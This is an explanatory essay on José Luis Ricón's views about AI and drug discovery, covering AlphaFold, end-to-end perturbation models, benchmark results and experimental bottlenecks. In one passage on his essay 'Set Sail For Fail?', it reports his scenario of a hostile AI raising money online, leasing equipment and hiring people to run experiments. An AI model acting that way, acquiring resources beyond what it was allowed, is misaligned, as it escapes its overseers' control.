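# José Luis Ricón on how AI will speed up scientific research

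## Who Ricón is and what he concluded from AlphaFold

José Luis Ricón writes Nintil, a blog on ageing, the organisation of science, technological progress and AI. He thinks machine learning could transform biology by predicting which treatments work, even where nobody can explain why they work. But he also expects slow experiments and missing data to hold the work back. Both views are already present in what he concluded from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein.

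### Career and main essays

Ricón worked in software before he turned to biology. In his Foresight Institute biography, *José Luis Ricón*, he lists jobs in machine learning, data science and software engineering, most notably at Twitter, and says he left tech in 2020 to study bottlenecks in ageing research. A bottleneck is the slowest necessary step in a process, which limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. His study led to Rejuvenome, a $70 million project that he co-founded, according to lifespan.io's profile *Astera*. The Buck Institute (2021) announced the project with the Astera Institute. Researchers planned to run large lifespan studies in genetically diverse mice, test treatments that might slow or reverse ageing, alone and in combination, and make the data open. The project wound down in September 2022.

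In January 2023 Ricón joined the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences as Head of Theory. He still had that title in July 2025, according to Stranded Technologies Podcast's *Jose Luis “Nintil” Ricón on Metascience, Longevity Biotech Pathways and Parallel Institutions* (2025). The company aims to add ten years to healthy human lifespan, and Retro Biosciences (2026) announced a financing round at a valuation of $1.8 billion. Ricón therefore writes about drug discovery while working for a company that is counting on faster progress in biology. He has also helped start a large animal study that ended early.

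Three essays on Ricón's blog, Nintil, matter most here. In *Set Sail For Fail?* (August 2022), he considers whether AI could endanger humanity without advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement or superhuman persuasion, and concludes that it could. He uses AlphaFold as an example of what greater intelligence might mean. He exempted the essay from the blog's standing offer to pay readers who find mistakes because it rambles and is shallow in places, so its asides should not carry too much weight. The main essay, *Notes on end-to-end biology* (January 2023), explains how a model trained on enough data might choose treatments directly, and what problems that plan faces. In *Systems Biology* (October 2025), he sounds more hopeful about human understanding, provided people accept a rough version built from ideas such as gene circuits or interactions between cells.

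### How a drug usually comes about

How much AlphaFold speeds up medicine depends on which part of the work it shortens. In the 2023 Nintil essay, Ricón lists the usual steps and illustrates them with atorvastatin, the cholesterol-lowering drug that Pfizer sold as Lipitor.

1. Researchers work out what goes wrong in the disease. In heart disease, LDL cholesterol is one of the drivers, and a chain of reactions known as the mevalonate pathway has a part in producing it.
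2. They pick a target, meaning the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug should act on. For atorvastatin this is HMG-CoA reductase, an enzyme in that pathway. Blocking a protein tends to be easier than boosting it.
3. They look for a small molecule that has the desired effect on the target. Usually they test a great many compounds, keep the promising ones and alter them until one works well. Atorvastatin blocks the enzyme, and the body then makes less LDL.
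4. They make sure that patients can take the molecule as a pill. Chemists have rules of thumb for guessing this in advance. Injected drugs, vaccines among them, skip the step.
5. They check for side effects. Statins, the family to which atorvastatin belongs, have some, but small ones beside the benefit. A drug of another kind, a gamma secretase inhibitor meant for Alzheimer's disease, raised the rate of skin cancer, and so was not worth using even if it treated the disease.

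(The sixth entry on his list is "Profit!")

Atorvastatin's real history was less tidy than the list. The drug grew out of research on two older molecules, lovastatin and mevastatin, which Ricón traces back to a search for antimicrobial agents in fermented fungus broths. He also points out that some features of the procedure exist for convenience. Researchers aim at a single target because one protein and one molecule that binds to it are easier to study than everything in a cell. They prefer pills because the body breaks small molecules down, so patients must take them repeatedly at home, and few would inject themselves every day.

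### What solved folding, and who was impressed

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which strongly affects what it does. Biologists long had to find each shape by experiment, for instance by X-ray crystallography, in which they crystallise the protein and record how it scatters X-rays. In November 2020 DeepMind (2020) announced that the organisers of CASP, a test of prediction methods held every two years, had recognised AlphaFold as a solution to the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids.

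Ricón first concludes that using a great deal of data and computing power worked for protein folding, with some caveats. Another approach was to isolate small pieces of protein, watch how they fold and derive rules. He grants that such work taught biologists, for example, that proteins contain recurring subunits and that amino acids without electrical polarity tend to sit near the centre of a compact, rounded protein. But it did not lead to a counterpart of the Navier–Stokes equations, the compact laws that govern the flow of fluids. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone will find such simple laws in biological systems, except in toy examples.

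The technical evidence mostly supports him. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who works on protein structure prediction, wrote *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) just after the contest, when DeepMind had disclosed only part of the method. He wrote that training used roughly 128 of Google's specialised AI chips for several weeks, which was a lot by academic standards but unsurprising for this type of problem. His best guess was that the system repairs a bad structure in about ten steps, and that these steps do not imitate physical folding. NEMO, an earlier program that followed the physics more closely, took around 200 steps.

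Still, "data and computing power" is a slightly incomplete explanation. AlphaFold also takes in the sequences of related proteins, and their known structures where available. AlQuraishi inferred that part of the network is also designed to account for the fact that a protein floating in solution has no preferred orientation. People supplied these ideas, and a team with the same chips and data but without the ideas might well have failed. Ricón's point still holds, because none of the ideas is a law of folding.

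Ricón also suggests that people outside the life sciences may have become much more optimistic about rapid drug development after AlphaFold, while people in drug discovery may have changed their minds only slightly. This is his impression and isn't based on a survey. AlQuraishi ran a Twitter poll, which he called very unscientific, in which around 80% of respondents were pretty excited or very excited about AlphaFold's performance and about 10% felt "meh". If the poll is roughly representative, biologists in general were impressed too, and the cool reception was limited to certain uses, including drug discovery.

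Ricón thinks both groups are partly right. In his view, predicted structures do little in the short term for the way companies now find drugs, but AlphaFold is a sign of much larger changes in the long term.

For the short term he relies on AlQuraishi, who had scolded university groups and drug companies in an earlier post, *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, for letting outsiders beat them. The argument in the 2020 post is that structures help in early discovery, roughly the third step on Ricón's list, when chemists look for a molecule that fits the target. Most of the cost of a drug comes after the chemistry, when the questions are about biology and physiology. Even if crystallography became so fast and routine that any company could have any structure it wanted, the economics of finding drugs would stay much the same. Good predictions are a substitute for crystallography, so they cannot change the economics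 any more than that would. For example, if all the work that depends on structures made up a tenth of a drug's cost (an invented figure), making that work free would save a tenth.

AlQuraishi's argument about costs does not rule out that a better molecule at the start could save a great deal of money by preventing failures at the end. But a protein's structure mainly helps a chemist judge whether a molecule will bind to it. It helps much less in judging whether the protein matters enough in the disease, and a molecule that fits the wrong target perfectly will still fail in patients. AlQuraishi also expected AlphaFold to affect drug discovery later than other parts of biology, because drug discovery needs structures of very high resolution.

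Overall, Ricón thought AlphaFold might do for protein structure what DNA sequencing did for genomics, over years and perhaps decades. In his passage on drugs, he also imagined medicines designed to act on several proteins and so shift an entire signalling pathway. Medicinal chemists now mostly try to target one protein and avoid affecting others.

Ricón bases the long-term half of his reading on that remark, which he takes as a hint that researchers will one day treat the state of a cell or a whole organism directly instead of starting from a target. AlQuraishi was more guarded. He noted that this area had seen many false starts and that the difficulties of dealing with a whole system remained formidable. He saw no reason to expect a change soon, though he thought a wide supply of structures might help. The long-term half of Ricón's reading is therefore much more his own bet than the short-term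 half, which a specialist's argument supports.

### The exchange with Carl Shulman about understanding

A few months before the biology essay, Ricón made a stronger claim in *Set Sail For Fail?*, writing that "in some deep sense" AlphaFold "'understands' protein folding and you don't." He argued that a person with pen, paper and an enormous amount of time could carry out every multiplication that AlphaFold performs and arrive at the right structure, but would still have no grasp of how the protein folds.

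Carl Shulman, who reviewed the essay before publication, objected that people had written protein-folding software by hand and understood how it worked. Ricón accepted this but replied that it did not settle the matter, because the handwritten programs run a simplified simulation of the physics to search for the arrangement with the lowest energy. They do not contain rules that would let a person see why a given protein takes its shape, for example that this amino acid has a certain charge and makes its neighbours curl up, or that those three probably form a pocket. Biologists do have some concepts at this level, such as the alpha helix and the beta sheet, two common local patterns, but these are not detailed enough for anyone to fold proteins by hand in a reasonable time.

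The two men seem to mean different things by "understanding". Shulman thinks it is enough to know what a procedure does and why it works. Ricón wants concepts that a person can use to reason their way to the answer. His favourite example has trouble meeting this demanding standard, because physicists cannot solve the Navier–Stokes equations by hand for most real flows either. Few people would conclude from this that physicists do not understand fluids.

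The claim about AlphaFold is also less precise than it sounds. AlQuraishi pointed out that the system learned from crystal structures, so it predicts what a protein looks like in a crystal, which may differ from its form in a living cell. He was also unsure how well it would predict the effect of a small change in the sequence, such as a mutation, which he considered a key test. A system that fully understood folding should pass it. Ricón wrote that he had no time for the longer discussion the word deserved. His remark establishes only that people can now have reliable answers to a biological question without knowing the reasons, and those answers may be enough for someone who wants a working drug.

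### Drug discovery since AlphaFold

According to an essay on AI for proteins on the Substack couteiral, finding a protein's structure often took years and millions of dollars, while AlphaFold could mostly do it in a few hours for a few dollars. The essayist expected a discovery of this size to lead to others, as CRISPR gene editing and the transistor did, but thinks it did not.

Michael Santoro (2026) makes nearly the same argument about drugs as AlQuraishi, with six more years of evidence. He writes that AI has transformed the search for molecules, but that most of the expense and failures in making a medicine have always come at other stages, where AI has so far added little.

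Trial results fit that description. Dubach reports a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, the first systematic study of AI-discovered drugs in human trials. In Phase I, which mostly tests safety, 80–90% of these drugs succeeded, against a historical average of 40–65%. In Phase II, which tests whether the drug treats the disease, about 40% succeeded, roughly the usual rate. Taking the middle of each range, about 34 of every 100 AI-discovered drugs that enter human trials would pass both phases, compared with about 21 of every 100 other drugs, and all of that gain comes from the safety stage.

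These figures are an imperfect test of AlphaFold. "AI-discovered" covers many methods, and drug development is so slow that most drugs with Phase II results by 2024 must have entered development before the 2020 version of AlphaFold existed. But the figures do suggest that better molecule design, by whatever method, has not yet made it easier to tell which drugs will work in patients.

So far, the evidence favours the short-term half of Ricón's reading, which people inside the industry share. Timmerman Report still describes the disagreement he did, between investors who call AI transformative and veteran drug hunters who expect one more disappointment. The long-term half of his reading remains open. AlphaFold has not been followed by a run of breakthroughs in protein research, which counts somewhat against treating it as the first of many. According to Santoro, 2026 is the first year in which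 a meaningful group of AI-designed drugs reaches Phase 3, the large trials that determine whether a drug works. Ricón is betting on models that choose a treatment directly from observations of a diseased cell or animal. Even good Phase 3 results would be weak evidence for that bet if the drugs act on a single target that people chose in the old way, as most did at the companies he surveyed in 2023.

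## His case for prediction without full understanding

Ricón favors predictive models because he doubts that anyone will find simple laws of biology. In his 2023 Nintil essay, he concludes that researchers should treat living systems as a black box, collect data where they can, and use machine learning to find how the inputs relate to the outputs. He finds it more practical to discuss which experiment to do next than to argue about what "understanding" means.

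Ricón takes part of the argument from notes by the physicist Michael Nielsen. A person with a vague idea of the solar system can build a sundial, but building an atomic clock requires deep knowledge of physics. When each new design takes months or years to build and test, a good explanation is valuable because it helps the designer decide what to try. AI researchers can automatically try trillions of possibilities and keep whatever improves the result, so they need much less explanation. The same approach can work in biology only to the extent that trials become cheap. Ricón thought in 2023 that they were getting cheaper. Reading and writing DNA had never cost less, and a new method had just cut the cost of testing genetic changes in cells by a factor of ten.

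Ricón thinks artificial neural networks are easier to understand than cells, so biologists who relied on them for predictions would be trading one mystery for an easier one. A network's units follow simple functions, and researchers have its complete wiring diagram and can run any experiment on it. The molecules in a cell are very different from one another, and biologists have to discover how they interact, often by indirect measurement. Cells also behave differently in a dish than in an organ. Ricón isn't sure how far anyone will get in understanding neural networks, but he is more hopeful about them than about cells.

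If he is right, researchers would have far more freedom to take apart a network that accurately predicts cell behavior than to take apart a cell. But they would learn how the network makes its predictions, which may not be how the cell works.

### From screening to a trained model

The method starts with phenotypic screening. Researchers compare diseased cells, or ideally a whole diseased animal, with healthy ones. They then try many perturbations (deliberate changes such as adding a drug or switching off a gene) and keep the ones that bring the diseased cells closer to health. They do not need to choose a target first. Ricón thinks this screening may be harder, but that it measures something closer to what patients need than whether a molecule binds to a protein.

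As evidence, he quotes a 2022 commentary by Jack Scannell and colleagues on why drug research became less productive. They give the example of antibacterial drugs, where screens of a few hundred compounds in living animals around 1930 were more productive than target-based screens of about ten million compounds in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Scannell and colleagues attribute this to predictive validity, or how well a result in a test system predicts the result in patients. Companies could easily see that they were testing more compounds at a lower cost per test, but it was harder to see that the tests now predicted results in patients less well.

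A rough calculation shows how the small screen could do better than the large one. If test scores follow a bell curve, the best of 300 compounds will typically score about 2.9 standard deviations above average, and the best of ten million about 5.3. The top scorer's expected performance in patients is its score multiplied by the correlation between the test and the outcome in patients. If, for illustration, that correlation is 0.6 for the small screen, its top scorer should be about 1.7 standard deviations better than average in patients. The large screen does worse than that if its correlation is below about 0.33. Testing some 30,000 times as many compounds less than doubles the top score, so a moderate loss of validity can cancel the benefit.

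Antibacterial drugs are a favourable example, though. Mice can carry the same bacterium that infects a patient, but they do not naturally get Alzheimer's disease. Chemists in 1930 also had not yet made the easiest discoveries. The successful screens used whole animals, so they support testing in animals more than testing in cells.

Ricón's next step is to train a model to predict which perturbation will work. In theory, he writes, the model needs only enough triplets of healthy state, diseased state and perturbation. A state could be a list of how active each gene is. Researchers would give the trained model a diseased state and a healthy one, and it would return a perturbation that leads from the first to the second.

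A model can also run in the other direction, taking a present state and an action and predicting the next state (*f*: *S* × *A* → *S*′). Adam Green describes this version in *A Future History of Biomedical Progress*, an essay on Markov Bio's website that was the main inspiration for Ricón's. Researchers can use such a model to try many actions on a computer and test only the most promising ones in the laboratory. Data for this version is easier to find, because an experiment in which a drug made the cells worse is still a good example of what the drug does.

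Current methods of measuring gene activity in individual cells destroy the cell, so neither kind of model can learn from before-and-after measurements of the same cell. Li, You and colleagues (2026) point out in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* that all such models have to compare populations of cells.

Ricón knows that people have made similar promises before. He quotes a 1981 *Discover* article, according to which only one in 8,000 compounds that companies screened reached the market and computers should improve the odds. He concedes that four decades later, drug approvals still depended on good thinking and exhaustive experiments.

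### The comparison with self-driving cars

Ricón explains the change he wants by comparing drug discovery with driving. Engineers once wrote software that found edges in a camera image, joined them into lines, matched the lines to lanes and kept the car between them. People designed every step and could follow it. In the end-to-end approach, engineers train one model to turn camera pixels directly into steering and motor commands. Ricón named Tesla and comma.ai as the companies closest to this. The car may still show a picture of what it has detected to reassure the driver, but the model can drive without it.

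In the comparison, a drug target is like a lane marking. Engineers worked with a few lines because a whole street scene was too complicated, much as drug researchers settle for a single protein. Starting with pills is like starting with driving on sunny days. Ricón expects the end-to-end method to require less of researchers, since they need only enough data and a capable model, not an understanding of what driving or disease fundamentally is. He adds that driving is a much easier problem than disease because engineers have plentiful data and realistic simulators.

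Even in driving, neither approach had clearly won when Green wrote. He counted Waymo among the companies that rely on hand-designed features and detailed maps, and expected them to lose. But by his own account, they had started offering rides without safety drivers in San Francisco, while the end-to-end companies had impressive demonstrations.

### Cells or whole organisms

Green wants to take the end-to-end idea further than Ricón. He would ideally train a model on diseased humans, perturbations and healthy humans. Since researchers can't experiment on people that way, he would use mice and organoids (small pieces of lab-grown tissue) and transfer the results to humans. He criticises Insitro, a drug company that uses machine learning, for modelling disease at the level of individual cells, and compares it with Waymo. As Ricón reads him, fixing cells is like teaching a car to recognise traffic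 cones, an intermediate step that a sufficiently general model would not need.

Green also tries to estimate how much more data is needed when learning from stand-ins for humans. The error of a neural network tends to fall as a power of the amount of training data. Green assumes that training on mice multiplies the exponent by a transfer coefficient, which is smaller the less mice resemble humans. If the coefficient is 0.5, matching a thousandfold increase in human data takes a millionfold increase in mouse data, because 10^(3 ÷ 0.5) = 10⁶. He admits that he may be misusing the mathematics. His conclusion agrees with an earlier result he quotes from Scannell: when good drugs are rare, a change of 0.1 in a test's correlation with patient outcomes can outweigh a tenfold or even hundredfold change in how efficiently researchers can run the test. Green would therefore put most effort into growing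 more realistic human tissue.

Ricón replies that cells may be better models than Green thinks. All cells work in the same fundamental way, and the parts of a body adjust to one another. Rejuvenated blood can probably affect other parts of the body, and a therapy that reaches 60% of a tissue may affect more than that, because cells signal each other.

He also thinks charging an electric car is a better comparison than recognising cones. Suppose an electric car has to cross the United States without human help. Having one model drive the car to the charger and a simple vision system plug it in is easier, and no worse, than training one network end to end to control both the car and the charging machine. In the same way, one model could choose which transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on and off) a cell should make, and researchers could separately look for a way to deliver them,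 for instance inside a harmless virus. If they can't deliver the first suggestion, they go back to the model for the next, which takes a little more trial and error but avoids the need for one enormous model.

Ricón also points out that doctors can replace old bone marrow with young marrow without changing the rest of the body, and that many successful drugs came from modelling only parts of the body. He thinks ageing is largely a decline in processes that all cell types share, so learning to fix cells in a dish and then to deliver the treatment to cells in the body would do much to treat ageing. He calls his preference for developing therapies with today's tools a hunch.

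This argument is more convincing when the parts of a system have little effect on each other. A car and a charger connect only at a plug, but a drug for Alzheimer's disease can affect more than the brain. A model of brain cells alone would not have predicted that the gamma secretase inhibitor for the disease would cause skin cancer. Trial and error would catch the problem, but possibly only after an expensive clinical trial.

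### Tests of the models he named

In January 2023 Ricón cited three models from 2022 as signs of change. GEARS predicts the effect of altering several genes together. PerturbNet, in his description, predicts how to shift a population of cells to a desired state. scFormer applied the transformer, the design behind large language models, to the same field. Researchers have since compared the first two, and later transformer models such as scGPT, with very simple methods.

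Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, used an experiment on a line of human leukaemia cells. Biologists had raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 genes in pairs. The models learned from all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. The simplest serious rival just added up the separate effects:

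predicted activity = activity after changing gene A + activity after changing gene B − activity in unchanged cells

All seven deep-learning models, including GEARS and scGPT, had substantially larger errors than this sum. The sum can't predict surprises, in which two genes together do something their separate effects would not suggest, so a trained model should be most useful there. But none of the models detected surprises better than a baseline that always predicted no change. For single genes that were not altered in the training data, no deep-learning model consistently beat the average of the training results. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had asked the models' developers to review the code, and they acknowledged using only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines.

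Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, found much the same in ten datasets and explained part of it. Many perturbations affect cells in similar ways, so a model can score well on almost any gene by predicting the common reaction. In one dataset, 46% of the perturbed cells were in the growth phase before DNA copying, compared with 25% of the unperturbed cells. For pairs of genes where the models had seen neither gene altered, a rule based on averages scored 11% higher than GEARS, the best of the trained models. Some models partly recovered the effects of groups of genes with related functions.

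*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* disputes the bleak reading, attributing the poor results largely to how people score the models. According to *Where Simple Baselines Fail*, which covers nine datasets, simple methods already come close to solving about 40% of the test cases, so an overall score combines those cases with ones where there is still something to learn.

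How the models are scored matters. Li and colleagues compared 13 models on 25 datasets with 24 measures. On most datasets, predicted and actual gene activity had a correlation above 0.95, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because a weak perturbation leaves most genes unchanged. PerturbNet was clearly best at picking out the genes that did change, with an average overlap of 0.56, while most of the other models failed on several datasets. So one of Ricón's three examples has held up fairly well. But for pairs of genes, simple addition and linear models often still performed best when the training data included at least one of the two genes.

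These are mostly tests of forward prediction. Ricón's triplets require the reverse, finding the perturbation that produces a given change. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) cites a test of this in cell lines missing from the training data, where GEARS and scGPT performed close to chance. Researchers could still use a forward model to search for treatments, but these two are not yet good enough to identify the right perturbation in unfamiliar cells.

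The results also bear on Ricón's argument with Green. If all cells work in the same fundamental way, a model should be able to apply what it learns from one cell type to another. Li and colleagues found no method that did so consistently. But in Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' single-gene tests, the best approach was a linear model first trained on perturbations in a different cell line, and it did better on genes that behaved similarly in the two lines. Cells seem to share something that a model can use, though less than Ricón's reply to Green suggests. The Arc Institute's 2026 competition tests this kind of transfer by requiring entrants to predict the effects of turning down genes in six cell lines for which their models have no perturbation data.

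The benchmarks don't support the search for simple laws, because an average or a linear model explains the biology no better than a neural network does. They also count against Ricón's hope that the new architectures of 2022 were a turning point. They fit better with his demand for more data, provided it is the right kind. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that training on large collections of unperturbed cells helped only a little, while training on perturbation experiments improved the predictions.

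### A success with reprogramming proteins

Prediction without explanation has worked better on a narrower problem at Retro Biosciences, where Ricón works. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes a joint project with Retro on the Yamanaka factors, four proteins that can turn adult cells back into stem cells. Typically fewer than 0.1% of cells convert, and the process can take three weeks or more. OpenAI trained a small model, GPT-4b micro, mostly on protein sequences, and Retro's scientists used it to generate new versions of two of the factors, SOX2 and KLF4.

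More than 30% of the SOX2 variants tested beat the natural protein at switching on markers of stem cells, although they differed from it by more than 100 of its 317 amino acids on average. Conventional screens usually have hit rates below 10%. The hit rate for KLF4 was nearly 50%, while an earlier attempt by experts had produced one success in 19. Laboratory cells made more than 50 times as much of the markers with the redesigned proteins as with the natural ones, but this does not mean that the cells became 50 times younger or that a patient benefited. OpenAI is also an interested party, and its account discloses that its chief executive, Sam Altman, is an investor in Retro.

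Ricón is not listed as a contributor, so the result is not evidence of his own work. The project does resemble the divided approach he defended against Green. People had already chosen the proteins, the model proposed sequences, and experiments showed which worked best. The new proteins still worked when the team later switched the delivery method from viruses to messenger RNA and used another cell type, from three donors over 50. At least in this case, design and delivery could be separate problems. But the model did not analyze a diseased cell and work out what to do about it, which is the harder task Ricón has in mind.

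### The 2025 essay on systems biology

By October 2025 Ricón was giving human ideas a larger role. In that year's Nintil essay he compares two ways of looking at disease. A geneticist looks for the gene responsible, which gives clear explanations and has led to good drugs, such as the PCSK9 inhibitors that lower cholesterol. Someone with a systems view looks at how cells and circuits of genes keep each other in a given state. This gives vaguer explanations but can lead to experiments that a geneticist might not think of. For example, putting the nucleus of a mouse cancer cell into an egg cell can produce an apparently healthy mouse, though one more prone to cancer later. Researchers know that this works but can't explain why step by step.

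Ricón mentions AI only once in the later essay, in an aside. On the standard view, he writes, people can understand biology only in a very local context, or else they have to give up "or leave it to AI to solve, maybe". In 2023 he more or less proposed leaving it to a model. Now he prefers to start with a rough human account that is good enough for the purpose. In both essays, though, he holds that a treatment can be worth having before anyone knows its mechanism, so he has not abandoned his earlier position.

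One of his examples suggests a problem with the earlier plan. Biologists used to think that senescent cells, which have stopped dividing, could never start again. A 2020 study reversed senescence using an incomplete diagram of what maintains it. Several other teams have used CRISPR to screen for genes involved in senescence, but they missed this mechanism, and each found different genes. Ricón suspects that cells can work around the loss of a single gene, whereas a drug may hit several related proteins at once. If so, a model trained only on single-gene perturbations could miss treatments of this kind, however much data it had.

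## Why he expects experiments, data and institutions to limit the pace

A model that predicts treatments can learn only from perturbations that somebody has tried and measured, so Ricón expects medical progress to be slow in places, however good the models become. He argues this most fully for experiments and fairly clearly for data, but readers have to piece together his views on institutions.

### Experiments on the human body

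In the 2023 Nintil essay, Ricón explains why driving is easier to automate than drug discovery. Customers could already buy a car that drove itself from San Francisco to Los Angeles, though not perfectly in every case. He credits plentiful data and realistic simulators, which had also let DeepMind's programs master chess and Go. Tesla's fleet records data from cars on real roads, the same system that the model will control. Engineers also understand the physics of driving well enough, and can render scenes realistically enough, to train a model on simulated journeys.

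Nobody can yet simulate a human body like this, and recording one is hard. Fighting an infection takes days, a pregnancy takes months, and some developmental processes take far longer. Doctors can draw blood only so often, and sampling organs is highly invasive. Researchers can learn something, with difficulty, from how people vary their diet and exercise, but people don't take random pills to help researchers model the effects.

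Ricón makes one exception, for human genetic data. Almost everyone has a different genome, so natural variation already works like a huge clinical trial, and large collections of sequenced genomes can point researchers to new drugs. These data are more useful for studying the effects of genes than those of a compound no human has ever taken.

For most other questions, researchers have to use animals, cells or organoids. Although Ricón defended cell models against Green, he also strongly favours testing in living animals. If a treatment makes one type of immune cell work better in a dish, researchers still need to see whether that cell fights cancer and infections better inside an animal. Animal tests usually take longer than tests on cells.

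In his 2022 Nintil essay *Set Sail For Fail?*, Ricón discusses a similar argument by the technology writer Kevin Kelly. Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that no AI could work out how cells age just by reading every paper and thinking. Experiments produce contradictory data, and researchers need more experiments to find the right hypothesis. Ricón calls this "a good argument". He writes that an AI would have to wait for real-world experiments unless it had enough computing power to simulate the world atom by atom.

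Kelly's argument is more convincing against instant discovery than against fast discovery. Ricón replies that an AI could raise money online, lease equipment, hire people and run the experiments. He has a hostile AI in mind, but a friendly one could do the same more openly. An AI could also choose its experiments better. Suppose one in ten drugs entering human trials works, and better choices raise this to two in ten. Companies would then need to test half as many drugs for each success, though each trial would take as long as before.

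A reply Ricón made in 2022 to an argument by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang looks weaker in light of his 2023 essay. Chiang had argued that progress depends on many people building on each other's work. Ricón answered that people had built up expertise at Go over millennia, and an AI still found powerful new moves by itself. But a computer can simulate Go perfectly and play millions of games, while medicine, by Ricón's 2023 account, has nothing similar.

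The programmer and political writer Curtis Yarvin gives a more general reason for doubt. He imagines a cat with an IQ of 14, a person with 140 and a superintelligence with 14,000. The person understands addition much better than the cat, but the superintelligence doesn't understand it much better than the person. Yarvin thinks the most useful patterns are the simplest, so people have already found most of them. He adds that no intelligence can simulate the world, which is why rocket engineers still need test stands.

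Ricón considers this largely correct and compares it to guessing the toss of a fair coin, which a genius gets right no more often than anyone else. If an outcome is partly random, the randomness limits how well anyone can predict it. For example, if half the variation in how patients respond to a drug is pure chance, even a perfect model can explain only the other half. A model that now explains 5% of the variation therefore has much more room to improve than one that explains 45%.

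Yarvin doesn't show which of these positions medicine is in. Ricón also concedes that a greater intelligence can find a pattern in what looks like noise to a lesser one. Protein folding, before and after AlphaFold, seems to be an example.

Yarvin concludes that an AI will have to test its machines physically, as people do. Ricón thinks this is reasonable but not "airtight". Testing has so far been crucial even for aeroplanes and rockets, which follow well-known physics and have parts that engineers can simulate. But in an earlier post he listed automated engineering as a future challenge for AI, and he notes that AI solved the video game StarCraft three years after that post.

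The history of aeroplanes suggests a middle position, in which computers take over much of the early sifting but not the final test. *Can Artificial Intelligence Accelerate Technological Progress?* (Nelson, Olugbade and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers in the twentieth century began testing new wing shapes in wind tunnels, and later on computers, instead of building and flying every design. Engineers still don't trust an aeroplane until it has flown safely many times. Drug researchers also sift candidates with computer models, cells and animals before testing them in patients, but these methods predict how a drug will perform in patients much less reliably than a wind tunnel predicts how an aeroplane will fly.

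The drug rentosertib gives an idea of how much time AI can save. Insilico, a biotechnology company, used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that the company takes an average of 12 to 18 months to choose a candidate for preclinical development, compared with the usual 2.5 to 4 years, which saves between one and three years.

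Clinical trials still take a long time. In the company's Phase IIa trial, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Those who took 60 mg once a day could forcibly breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but the groups averaged fewer than 20 patients each.

The Phase 3 trial is due to enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had given the first patient a dose. Each patient's treatment will take about as long as the lower estimate of the time AI saved at the beginning, and the company also has to recruit the patients and analyse the results. A faster computer can't shorten the treatment if doctors want to know how patients' lungs change over a year.

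### What papers leave out

In January 2023, Ricón thought that training a language model on all of Sci-Hub, a website with pirated copies of about 80 million scientific papers, was feasible but that the results would probably disappoint. The idea was to ask the model to design drugs or explain why Alzheimer's disease happens. Some people hoped that language models could make many new experiments unnecessary by learning from old ones.

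Ricón pointed out that people had already trained language models on tens of millions of papers without solving science. ScholarBERT had learned from 75 million papers containing 221 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and Meta's Galactica had learned from 48 million papers containing 88 billion tokens.

ScholarBERT was weak evidence about what a larger model could do. It had 770 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Researchers also mostly use BERT-type models to classify text, not to propose ideas. Ricón acknowledged that a model 100 times larger might do better, but he doubted it.

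Ricón complained that language models were very conservative, and wrote that it would be a different matter if they proposed new hypotheses or unintuitive but promising experiments. This part of his objection is weaker now that the models are far larger and more capable. Google has also demonstrated an "AI co-scientist", cited by Nelson and colleagues, that generates hypotheses.

His argument about missing data has held up better, because it doesn't depend on the size of the model. A paper usually outlines an experiment and gives some of the results, but the raw or processed data often isn't available there or anywhere else on the public internet. ScholarBERT's training data averages about 2,900 tokens per paper, while an experiment that measures 20,000 genes in each of 100,000 cells produces two billion numbers. A model can't recover most of those numbers from a few pages of text.

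Ricón also agreed with the biotechnologist Sam Rodriques, who doubted that even an AI trained on the whole scientific literature could predict which drugs would work for a disease that nobody understands and no existing drug treats. Publishing all the old data wouldn't help enough either if nobody has run the necessary experiments.

Ricón's 2022 essay on Nintil may offer the best reply. He had once guessed that CD38, a protein, was connected to NAD, a molecule cells use in metabolism, because he happened to remember facts about both. He later learned that a recent paper had already confirmed the connection by experiment. A model that remembered every published fact could presumably find many such connections without any raw data. But guesses like Ricón's still have to be tested, so an AI that made thousands of good ones would create more work for laboratories.

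Researchers could also collect the missing data. Ricón cites the software developer Bert Hubert, who suggested in 2019 that people may never understand biology, and that the only hope would then be to put everything they learn into excellent databases for computers to make sense of. Ricón thought falling costs made collecting data more realistic, but someone still has to choose the experiments, run them and put the results into a usable form.

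Nelson and colleagues interviewed 32 American academics who had done this kind of work in materials science and manufacturing. They compiled most of their contact list in 2024, and only a few interviewees discussed language models. The results are therefore mainly about models that learn to predict measurements, the kind Ricón also wants for biology.

Most of the researchers found the models useful. Twenty-six said they could get results faster or more cheaply for a given accuracy, and 16 said they could solve problems that they couldn't solve before. But 24 described problems with accuracy, especially where the training data was sparse. One contrasted the models with Newton's second law, which works for both a golf ball and a planet.

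Preparing the data could also use up the savings. One researcher's group had cut the number of experiments or simulations it needed by 30 to 50 percent, but it spent all the effort it saved on deciding how to generate and analyse the data. Nine of the researchers said AI had not yet saved resources in their own work. A 2023 study by Ribeiro and colleagues, which Nelson and colleagues cite, found a similar problem in bioscience laboratories, where automation created a lot of routine work cleaning up data and maintaining machines.

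Biologists probably have to check many more predictions in the laboratory than materials scientists do. One interviewee described using machine learning to screen tens of thousands of materials, then checking about a hundred of the best with accurate calculations based on quantum mechanics. If Ricón is right that biology has no simple laws, biologists have no comparable calculation for a whole cell.

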